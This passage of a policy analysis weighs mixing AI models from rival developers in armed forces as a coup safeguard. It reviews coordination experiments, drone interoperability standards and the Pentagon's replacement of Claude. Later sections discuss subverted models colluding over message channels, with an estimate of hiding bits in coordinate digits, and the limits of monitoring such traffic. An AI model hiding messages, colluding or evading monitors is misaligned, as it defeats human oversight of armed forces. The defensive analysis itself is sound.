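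An army would compare a mixed team with the best available model, not with an average, so the table also gives the coordination score of a team that uses only that model. The mixed teams' scores are calculated from the differences that Tessera and colleagues published.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Best model's own team | Average of the three models' own teams | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
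| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B | 17.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 | 17.5 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 31B, Qwen 3.6 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini, Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B | 17.5 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 26B, Gemma 31B, Gemini | 17.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Average | 14.7 | 9.6 | 6.3 |

The mixed teams scored 8.4 points below the best model by this measure. Using weaker models in some roles accounts for 5.1 of those points, and mixing different models accounts for the other 3.3. An army could reduce the 5.1-point loss by choosing suppliers whose models perform about equally well.

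Gemma is Google's family of smaller models. The team of Gemini and two Gemma models fell from 11.9 to 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior, but only to 8.6 when the three changed roles, so about half of the larger loss came from how the roles were assigned. The three all-Google teams lost 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.7 for the three that mixed developers. Six teams are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing here suggests that models from one company work together especially well.

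Preventing models from communicating reduced coordination more than mixing different models did. When Tessera and colleagues removed the message channel from the all-Gemini team, its coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, a loss of 70 per cent. The score of a team of three Gemma 31B models fell from 8.8 to 3.8, or 57 per cent. Mixing models lowered the six mixed teams' average score by about a third, and only the worst of them lost as large a share as the teams without a message channel. A government that mixed models and then barred them from communicating would probably lose more coordination from the ban than from the mixing.

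Different models might clash because they plan differently. Timing came up in 36 per cent of Gemini's messages and 22 per cent of Gemma's. Gemini's private notes contained an ordered plan in 69 per cent of entries, compared with 33 per cent for Gemma, which mostly wrote a line about the current situation. A Gemini agent's plan may therefore rely on help on turn 10 from a Gemma teammate that has moved elsewhere. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may struggle to align their conventions and planning, but they did not test whether this caused the losses.

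The researchers call their results for mixed teams initial evidence. The results come from one game and six teams, two of which had the same three models, and most of the teams played only ten times. If mixing made no difference and the teams were independent, all six would fall below their baselines by chance about once in 64 experiments. But the teams shared models and baselines, so the actual probability is higher. Developers have also released stronger models since, and none of the teams had practiced together.

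### Mazes and hidden numbers

Copies of the same model can also misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a small maze in which each could see only about half of the squares. The two had to share what they knew and agree on every move. Most of the 32 models did much worse with a copy of themselves than they did alone with both halves of the map. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one gave the row first in its coordinates and the other gave the column first. Neither noticed at the start, because the first and last squares were (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same both ways. An artillery unit could misread a map reference in the same way, even if it ran the same model as the unit that sent it.

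Mixed pairs rarely did better than the stronger model did with its own copy. Their scores also depended on which model spoke first. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did worse together than either did with its own copy. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4's pairings with models from two other companies, which scored higher than any of the three models did with its own copy, although the difference was within the margin of error.

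After adjusting for factors such as the models' strength, Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement were 40 per cent lower between copies of the same model than between different models. When copies disagreed, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue over strategy or the meaning of terms. Disagreement was sometimes useful. Grok 3 mini, one of the best partners, challenged wrong moves instead of giving way, and in one case got a Gemini model to recognise its mistake.

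Much depended on the opening message. When o3 went first, it explained how it would number the squares, described its map and asked for the missing parts. Davidson and colleagues tried having o3 write only that first message and then replacing o3 with the weaker model, and the weaker pair did far better. Bringing o3 into a conversation between two weak models later on helped less, partly because o3 tended to copy their style. A good start can therefore remove some of a mixed pair's loss, so the loss doesn't depend only on which two models are paired.

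In another experiment, the agents could not talk. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had each player pick a number so that the group's total would match a hidden target. After each round, everyone learned only how far off the total was, or only whether it was too high or too low. In groups of two or three that learned the exact error, mixed teams took 13.8 rounds on average, with unsolved games counted as 15. Same-model teams took between 5.0 and 11.3 rounds, depending on the model and the prompt, and people took 4.3. When players learned only the direction of the error, the mixed teams did about as well as the others, taking 8.4 rounds against 6.7 to 9.0.

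Players in this game have to allow for how the others will react. If the total is 30 too low and three players each add 30, it will be 60 too high in the next round. The language models usually overreacted like this. Their adjustments imply that they would add about 42 in total to correct a shortfall of 30, while people would add about 23. Some people, but no AI agents, also kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to adjust. Maini and colleagues found that mixing models made the players' behaviour more varied but not complementary. The models were fairly old, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, so newer ones may overreact less.

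### Partners that never trained together

Researchers found a more extreme version of this problem in the card game Hanabi before language models became common. All the players are on one team, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. They may give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, so good players put extra meaning into their hints. One team might use "this card is red" to mean "play your newest card", while another uses the same hint to mean "throw away your oldest one".

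AI agents that learn Hanabi by trial and error can invent such codes. The code works in self-play, where copies of one agent play together, because every copy knows it. In cross-play, where an agent plays with partners from a different training run, a partner may misread the hint and make the wrong move. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) notes that older agents of this kind scored significantly worse in cross-play than in self-play. If two companies separately trained drones to fight in swarms, each swarm might fight very well on its own but be unable to work with the other.

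Language models seem to cope better with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* teamed one copy of Grok 3 Mini with one to four copies of o4-mini. In self-play, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between the two. The evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models, but the drop from Grok 3 Mini's score looks more like the effect of adding a weaker model than a failure to coordinate. A likely reason is that both models learned from much of the same human writing, so they share a language and many conventions. This shared training may also explain why models from different developers make so many of the same mistakes. The models that coordinate best in an army may therefore also be the most likely to fail at the same time.

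A common background helps most when agents cannot communicate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that players from the same model family coordinated better in games without communication. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of a model that were told their partner was a copy. Pairs did better in most games than they would have at the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, especially when success meant choosing the same action. Larger teams were much less reliable, and most models fell below this baseline when each player had three possible actions. Using identical models may therefore help a large force less than experiments with pairs suggest.

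Joint training might teach different models to cooperate. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose agents shared one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with teams whose agents each had their own. With a small model, the separate agents scored 61.1 on mathematics problems and the shared ones 59.0; with a larger model, the scores were 60.7 and 62.3. But under the standard training method, the agents in one team of three separate agents that searched for information learned to stop searching, so the team scored 28.0, compared with 41.5 for a team with shared weights. Calibrating the training signal separately for each agent raised the first team's score to 43.8.

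The separate agents in that experiment all started as copies of the same model, so they were more alike than two companies' models would be. Companies would also have to let their models train together, and a flaw in that training could then affect all of them.

### Copies that all make the same choice

Being identical is a handicap when agents need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs and two places to send them, one with room for six and the other with room for two. When the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger place in each of the 24 trials, so they completed six jobs when they could have completed eight. A single-model force might send too many drones down one road or at one target for the same reason, particularly if the enemy had jammed the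 radios the drones would use to divide the work.

A second model would help only if it behaved differently from the first. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave AI agents and people the same traffic forecast. Agents running the same model reacted alike and avoided a road, leaving it with spare capacity. Of the 240 people, 129 had an average journey of less than an hour, and no agent did. Groups that combined people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. However, two other model families also tended to avoid the road, so adding them might have changed little.

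An army can also prevent crowding without buying a second model, by telling each unit where to go. A mixture of models helps most when there is no time or channel for such orders, but that is also when different models are most likely to predict each other's actions wrongly.

### Why votes and divided work favour mixtures

Teams of different models do best when the agents answer separately and their answers are then combined. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two varied agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones when they settled questions by voting or debate. The agents used small open models, and the variety included different instructions as well as different models.

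Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, explain this with a formula from survey statistics. If *N* agents agree with one another to a degree *ρ*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the group is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. In their debates on a hard multiple-choice test, *ρ* was about 0.85 for copies of one model, so thirty copies were worth only about 1.2 independent agents. If a mixture lowered *ρ* to 0.4, thirty agents would be worth about 2.4. Debate added no variety, because the copies already gave nearly the same answers before it began. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models got past this limit.

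The same difference between two AI models can improve an intelligence estimate but spoil a joint attack. When models vote on an estimate, a second model is useful if it is right when the first is wrong, and neither has to predict the other's answer. In a joint attack, a unit that arrives late because it interpreted the plan differently contributes nothing, even if its interpretation was reasonable.

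Mixtures can also save money when agents take turns. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all sixteen pairings of four models in five fields, with one model planning each task and another carrying it out. It compared each mixed pair's success rate with the rate the same money would buy from the two models working separately. For example, if a team using only one model costs $1 a task and solves 40 per cent of tasks, and a team using only the other costs $3 and solves 60 per cent, a mixed pair that costs $2 must solve more than 50 per cent to be better value.

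On software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor beat this standard by 44 percentage points. With the roles reversed, the pair fell 8 points short, and Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 fell 36 points short. In the best cases, a mixed pair matched the most accurate single-model team at a twelfth of the cost. This was because carrying out a plan usually costs far more than making it, and a mixed pair could use a cheaper model to carry it out.

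The division of work in these results resembles that of an army that uses one model to plan supplies and another to drive the trucks. The results are less relevant to two brigades that attack together, because an executor can read the finished plan before it starts, whereas the brigades act at the same time. As in ALEM, changing which model does which job can matter as much as changing the models.

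Sharing scattered information takes more coordination than voting but less than joint action. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested agents on puzzles in which the shared facts point to the wrong answer and each agent holds a private clue to the right one. Neighbouring units that each see part of an enemy force are in a similar position. Agents that took turns to speak answered 26 per cent of the puzzles correctly. When a controller chose who should speak next and what to ask, this rose to 83 per cent. Babu and colleagues report that the method also worked in groups of different models, and that groups of strong models from different families were among those that gained most.

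### Copies that serve different people

Different purposes can divide a team even if every agent runs the same model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had a separate agent. The study did not mix models within a team, so it does not measure whether mixing them makes coordination worse.

In one test, AI agents divided a limited computing budget among researchers who each wanted their own jobs done. A single copy of Claude Opus 5 serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. A team of copies achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

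Messages often arrived too late. In a test with group bookings and food orders, one person's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but the agent had seen it before committing in only 47 to 67 per cent. More messaging did not always help. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams without messaging booked 81 per cent of patients successfully, compared with about 70 per cent for teams with it. The teams without messaging still shared a calendar and written notes on the patients, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

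Clear instructions restored much of the lost performance. In the clinic, rules on when to book a patient and how to use information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent of a single agent serving everyone. In a test where agents queued to add changes to shared software, telling them the priorities and giving them a leader raised their result from 81 to 97 per cent of the best possible.

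Unlike these agents, an army's units share a goal, but their commanders still compete for fuel, artillery and air support. If a state gave each developer's units a separate commander, it would add this competition to any coordination problems caused by mixing models. Paliskara and colleagues' results suggest that dividing command could do more harm than mixing models, although the two sets of experiments used different tasks and scores.

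### How much carries over to combat

ALEM resembles combat more than the other experiments do. Its agents have different jobs, see only part of the field, must act at the same moment and can hit their own side. But the game is turn-based, so the monsters wait while each agent thinks, and nobody jams the messages or studies the team for weaknesses. Misunderstandings would probably do more harm in real fighting. An army would also test its models together and give them common procedures before a war, whereas the models in Tessera and colleagues' teams first worked together in the game.

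The experiments also mix models more finely than an army would need to. In most mixed ALEM teams, every member ran a different model, so every joint task involved different models. If each brigade used a single model, most joint tasks would be between copies of the same model. Suppose that a tenth of an army's joint tasks involve units with different models, and that those tasks are a third less successful, as they were on average for the ALEM teams. Mixing models would then make the army's joint tasks only about 3 per cent less successful overall, on top of the loss from giving some brigades a weaker model.

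That figure could easily be too low. An enemy who knew where two models' sectors met would have good reason to attack there, so the few tasks that crossed the boundary might decide the battle. There would also be more of these tasks if a state that feared a coup stationed units with different models close together.

In none of these experiments did agents in the mixed teams have reason to suspect that a teammate had changed sides, so they could act on its messages at once. Models in a mixed-model force might have to check each other's requests before helping, in case one of them has been subverted. In ALEM, an agent that spent even one turn checking would miss a task that required everyone to act together.

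## Can common standards remove the cost without removing the safeguard?

Many problems in mixed teams look like ones an engineer could fix. If two models write map references in different orders, an engineer can make both use the same one. Engineers call this an interoperability problem, where interoperability is the ability of units or systems to exchange information and act together. They usually solve it by agreeing on message formats, maps, ways of telling friend from enemy, and a procedure for handing over a task. A brigade that followed these standards could run any developer's model, and its neighbours would not need to know which one.

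Armed forces wanted such rules long before language models existed. *Designing Unmanned Systems with Greater Autonomy* (Gonzales and Harting, 2014) noted that uncrewed vehicles used different communication systems, which limited what they could share with soldiers and nearby vehicles. It proposed a partly open design that would accept new software modules. The US Air Force now has a standard with a similar purpose for its uncrewed jets.

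### Changing pilots in mid-air

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. General Atomics makes one type, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes another, the YFQ-44A. The Air Force buys their mission software separately from the aircraft, and all of it must follow a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA.

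Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that A-GRA separates flight software from mission software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and safe, and each airframe needs its own. Mission software determines how to carry out a human pilot's instructions. The two connect through a government-owned interface, so a company can update the mission software without changing the flight software.

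On 24 February 2026 a YFQ-44A changed its mission software in flight. It completed a series of tests under Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's Lattice, repeated the tests and landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. ASDNews' *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo* (2025) and Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describe similar switches on two other aircraft.

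| Aircraft and maker | Mission software and developer | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A, General Atomics | Sidekick, Collins Aerospace | February 2026, with an operator on the ground giving commands |
| YFQ-44A, Anduril | Hivemind, Shield AI; then Lattice, Anduril | February 2026, both in one flight |
| MQ-20, General Atomics | Government software; then Hivemind, Shield AI | 2025, both in one flight |
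| Talon IQ, Northrop Grumman | Hivemind, Shield AI; then Prism, Northrop Grumman | 2026, both in one flight |

Shield AI had also flown Hivemind on a simulated YFQ-42A by early 2026, but the Air Force had paired the company with Anduril's aircraft for real flights. A Shield AI employee said connecting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes only weeks. UK Defence Journal quotes Anduril's Jason Levin as calling the addition of another company's software "a significant technical endeavor", even with the standard.

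The flight software matters for the safeguard too. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A fault or a hidden loyalty in the flight software could affect every aircraft of the type, whichever company's mission software it carried. But the state could also benefit from having one company write the flight software and another the mission software. The flight software could then contain the off-switch that Forethought recommends, and a subverted mission model would be less able to disable it.

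All of these switches happened within a single aircraft, which ran one program after another. They are good evidence that an air force could replace a supplier quickly, but much weaker evidence that two aircraft with different software could fight together.

Nobody appears to have reported a flight that tested this. On 26 October 2026 Hivemind flew several of the wingmen in formation (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*), and they practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Both types of wingman had taken part in a five-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July, but the Air Force statement quoted by the defence news site TWZ (2026) does not mention any manoeuvre that the two types carried out together.

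The Air Force designed A-GRA for a different purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes the aim as preventing "vendor lock", in which a buyer can't leave its supplier. A fleet's owner could avoid vendor lock while running only one model at a time, as long as it could replace that model.

### Drones from several makers

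Companies have flown mixed groups of smaller drones. In Munich in December 2025, Auterion (2025) combined eight small attack drones and two larger fixed-wing ones in a single simulated or live strike sequence, with human operators guiding them.

Auterion described the demonstration as a live run of the whole process, from finding a target to striking it. Janes reports that the drones came from three makers, one Dutch, one German and one Ukrainian. DroneXL (2025) reports that in earlier demonstrations every drone had to come from the same maker and run identical software.

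The Munich drones had different makers, but the same Auterion program, Nemyx, coordinated all of them. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a similar test, in which Shield AI's Hivemind coordinated the company's own V-BAT aircraft with several drones from another maker, Destinus. Both fleets mixed vehicles under a single program, which is almost the reverse of the safeguard. Anyone who subverted Nemyx could reach all three makers' drones. Resilience Media's *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* adds that any drone running Auterion's software can join the swarm, which gives whoever controls the updates commercial leverage over everyone in it.

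The Pentagon is also looking for a common layer above the vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intentions into orders for any kind of vehicle. The vehicles could run different models, but they would all take orders from the same orchestrator. A state could buy two orchestrators from different developers, but the two would then have to plan together, which would recreate the original problem one level higher.

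An open standard with no single owner avoids some of this. One example is MAVLink-M, a standard for small military drones and the equipment they carry. Dronecode, an open-source drone project, reports that more than a dozen companies have tried it on real hardware. The standard is meant to let one maker's camera work on another maker's aircraft, which is much easier than getting two AI models to plan an attack together.

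### Ukraine's mixed fleet

Ukraine has used far more kinds of drones in war than any of these demonstrations did. Hundreds of Ukrainian companies make them, and allies have sent many more types. Different types often need different controllers, batteries, spare parts and fittings for explosives, so pilots who change drones have to learn new equipment and workshops have to stock a wider range of parts. Western artillery caused the same problem, because countries sent a few guns at a time and each model needed its own training and spares.

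An army with several types of equipment needs more spare parts in stock, even if it loses no more equipment. Suppose a brigade with one type of drone breaks an average of 100 motors a week, and breakages are random and independent. The weekly number will usually stay within about two standard deviations of the average, or 2 × √100 = 20, so a stock of 120 is enough in nearly every week. If the brigade instead has four types of drone, each with its own motor, and breaks an average of 25 motors of each type a week, it needs 25 + 2 × √25 = 35 of each, or 140 altogether. The reserve above average use doubles from 20 to 40. In general, *n* equally common types need √*n* times the reserve of a single type.

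A force that uses several AI models could avoid most of this cost by running them all on the same type of vehicle, because the vehicles would then use the same spare parts. It would still have to test and update each model and train people to use it.

Variety in its drones helped Ukraine against jamming. A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link with noise, but only on the frequencies it covers, so Ukrainian makers and units keep changing frequencies. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which radio noise cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Others can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target if they lose the link. A good jammer can therefore stop some drones while others get through. However, Ukraine's jammers have often disrupted its own drones, and this becomes harder to avoid as its units use more frequencies.

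These gains came from differences in the thing the enemy was attacking. Using several AI models would bring the same benefit only if the models differed in whatever the enemy tried to exploit.

Ukraine's units share information through Delta, the system whose fast updates Kreps describes. It puts reports and video from many sources on one map, so a unit can use what a neighbour's drone has seen without knowing how to fly that drone. Delta is good evidence that armies can exchange data across a varied fleet in wartime, but people still read the map, decide what it means and arrange the attack. A shared system is also a target for hackers. In December 2022, hackers used a hijacked defence ministry email account to send Delta's users malicious software disguised as an update to its security certificates.

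### Sharing data and sharing intentions

Machines need a stricter version of what people get from such a map. Open Arsenal's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026) publishes the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), an American standard for messages between machines. It defines messages for commands and battlefield information, and the patterns in which machines exchange them. A programme adopts only the messages it needs and can choose how to encode and transmit them. Two systems that follow UCI may therefore need extra work before they can exchange anything, but engineers know how to do that work.

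Data describe the world, for example that a vehicle is at this position, moving north and probably hostile. An intention is what a unit plans to do, why, and what would make it change the plan. A standard message can easily carry the first part, such as "attack this vehicle at 14:05". But if the vehicle drives off at 14:03, a neighbouring unit also needs to know whether the sender will chase it, wait or choose another target.

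Writing all of this down in advance is hard. If a joint attack has ten moments at which events can go one of two ways, it can unfold in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways, and a complete plan would need an answer for each. The units can instead send a message at each moment, as long as their radios work. Copies of one model may need fewer messages, because they will often make the same choice from the same information. A failed link would therefore harm coordination more between models from different developers, though even copies coordinated far worse in the game ALEM when researchers removed the message channel.

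Human armies reduce the problem by teaching common doctrine and telling junior officers the purpose of an order, so that they can improvise sensibly. Engineers could give models a book of standard plays, such as a rule that the northern aircraft always follows a moving target. This works for situations somebody foresaw, but only if the models apply the rules in the same way, which a standard interface does not ensure. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit experimenting with the American wingmen, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their mission systems are neither the same nor completely equal.

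Jensen also wants pilots to be able to ask a language model why the software acted as it did, but this feature is still in development. If pilots can't yet get a reliable explanation of one drone's actions after a flight, it will be hard to get two drones to exchange such explanations while flying.

Ordinary language would be the most flexible way for models to share intentions. Language models from different developers can already use it to communicate with each other, including about situations that no message format covers. It would also give them the most freedom to plan things their commanders had not ordered.

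### The same channel can carry a plot

If different models can use a channel to plan an attack together, they could also use it to agree to disobey. A message such as "Hold the bridge until I have crossed, then follow me" is as useful to units seizing the capital as it is to units at the front. Rulers who fear coups restrict contact between their officers for this reason. A message format alone cannot separate the two uses, because they differ in who ordered the operation and what it is for.

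Standards may add a new risk. If every model reads messages through the same government-approved program, a flaw in that program could let an attacker compromise all of them. The state could ask each developer to write its own message reader, but that would bring back some of the mismatches the standard was meant to remove.

A single subverted model could also misuse the channel by sending loyal units false reports or attacking their software. A state that wants both the safeguard and an effective army has to limit what models can do with the channel while still letting them fight.

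### Ways to control the channel

Narrow message formats leave the models less room to collude. A request for artillery might contain only a position, a time, a type of shell and a priority, with no space for persuasion. Short messages are quick to send and read, so the restriction causes almost no delay. However, units lose some flexibility because they can't propose a manoeuvre that the format doesn't include.

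Even a narrow format can hide a message. Suppose a unit reports 1,000 targets a day, each with two coordinates to the nearest metre, and nobody would notice if the last digit of each coordinate were wrong. A decimal digit can carry log₂10, or about 3.3, bits, so the reports could hide about 6,600 bits a day, enough for roughly 800 characters of text. Rounding positions to the nearest ten metres would prevent this but make the reports less accurate. To exchange hidden messages, the models would also need a shared code, which copies of one model could probably work out more easily than models from different developers.

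Armed forces have used fixed formats for decades to make communication fast and reliable, for example in Link 16, NATO's main tactical data link. Nobody appears to have tested whether such formats would stop AI models in an army from conspiring.

An army could instead allow richer messages and record them all. Recording takes little time, and models remain free to improvise. The difficulty is reading the record soon enough. If 1,000 units each send a message every ten seconds, they produce 8.64 million a day. A person spending five seconds on each message could read 5,760 in eight hours, so reading everything would take 1,500 people. AI would have to do most of the reading, and Forethought's suggestion that rival developers' models monitor one another would apply here. Holding each message until the monitor has checked it would slow the army down, but if the monitor checks messages after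 delivery, a plot that takes ten minutes may be over before anyone sees the warning.

Recording messages is ordinary practice on computer networks, and AI companies already use models to check what their agents write. An army would find it much harder to prevent a coup with these methods, because anyone who subverted a model would have strong reason to make its messages look routine.

Putting human officers between units keeps more judgement in the process but takes the most time. The American wingmen already work partly in this way. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October 2026. A pilot could in principle direct two drones with different software, and the drones would not have to exchange messages. But this would give up much of the speed of autonomous machines. If each drone needs a new instruction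 every 20 seconds, and the pilot takes five seconds to give one, directing four drones leaves the pilot no time to fly the fighter.

An officer could save time by approving a whole plan and leaving the drones to carry it out, but time is lost if the plan fails and the drones have to wait for a new one. The officer also has to understand what the models propose, or approval becomes a formality. Tests so far have put people in charge of drones to direct them, not to inspect messages between different developers' models.

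A state might also keep the links closed in peacetime and open them only for war. Armies already control who can join a radio network by issuing encryption keys, so the technology exists, but using it to keep AI models apart until a war begins is only a proposal. The arrangement would cause no delay once the links were open. However, the real units could never rehearse together, and poor joint training was one of the main weaknesses of coup-proofed armies.

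Simulation could recover part of that training. The army could let copies of the models practise with full communication on isolated computers, then delete the copies, so that no agreement they reached could pass directly to the units in the field. Engineers would study the results and put the useful lessons into the next update, but they would have to make sure the update did not carry a hidden agreement.

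Keeping the links closed until war also requires someone to decide when the war has begun. The units would be unable to plan together in a surprise attack, and plotters could invent an emergency to get the links opened. Plotters also sometimes act during wars, as in Mali's 2012 coup and Wagner's 2023 mutiny.

These measures can be combined. Before an attack, models could exchange detailed plans over a recorded channel while officers check the plans, and during the fighting they could send only short messages in a fixed format. This would keep most of the speed in operations that go as expected. It would work worst when the enemy did something new and the units had to make a new plan immediately, which is also when Quinlivan expected an army and a ruler's guard to fail.

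## Are armed forces moving toward one model or several?

Even if engineers made it easy to use different models side by side in combat, an army might drift towards using only one. Most people who can choose a model pick the best, so one that is slightly better at most tasks can end up doing nearly all the work. The formula for the effective number of rival forces also works for models. Suppose an army offers three models, and 80 per cent of the work goes to the first, 15 per cent to the second and 5 per cent to the third. The effective number is 1 / (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), or about 1.5, half the number on offer.

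A model adopted early is hard to replace once it is integrated into an armed force's systems. Engineers connect it to databases, write instructions that suit its quirks and test the results, while staff learn what it tends to get wrong. A rival has to be good enough to justify repeating this work. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the American armed forces already rely so heavily on a single vendor in some areas that they have little freedom to switch to a more effective or more secure product.

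A foreign threat adds political pressure to use a single model. An official who gives a third of the brigades the second-best model has to justify that choice to the soldiers in those brigades, even though the coup it guards against may never happen. If Talmadge is right that rulers organise their armies against whichever threat looks greatest, a government that fears a foreign enemy more than its own officers will want the best model everywhere.

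### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's recent dealings with AI companies are a partial test of this argument, since they concern office work and software that helps people choose targets. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for national security work.

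The four contracts did not lead to equal use of the four models. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the military's classified networks. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the armed forces use in many targeting operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

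The break came over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from a court opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for "lethal autonomous warfare". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

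The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, and Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

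The Pentagon had another supplier within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, according to Scientific American. Removing Claude took much longer, partly because the United States was at war with Iran. Claude remained a key part of that campaign through Maven, according to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other models.

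The last part of the removal seems to have been slow. On 26 August the Russian business site BFM.ru reported in *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* that 90 per cent of Anthropic products had already been removed. Two weeks later Michael still put the figure at about 90 per cent, although he said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". According to a South Korean summary by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed an end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model.

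On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude and that this had not affected operations. He said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

If these accounts are right, replacing the model took about seven months from the order of 6 March. The president had ordered the Pentagon to hurry, so this is strong evidence that integration makes a model hard to replace. It also shows that an army can replace one within a year. A force whose models made the fighting decisions would probably need longer, because it would have to test how the new model behaved in combat.

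### The court case

Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the wider campaign against the company, including the instruction that military contractors stop doing unrelated business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

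On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

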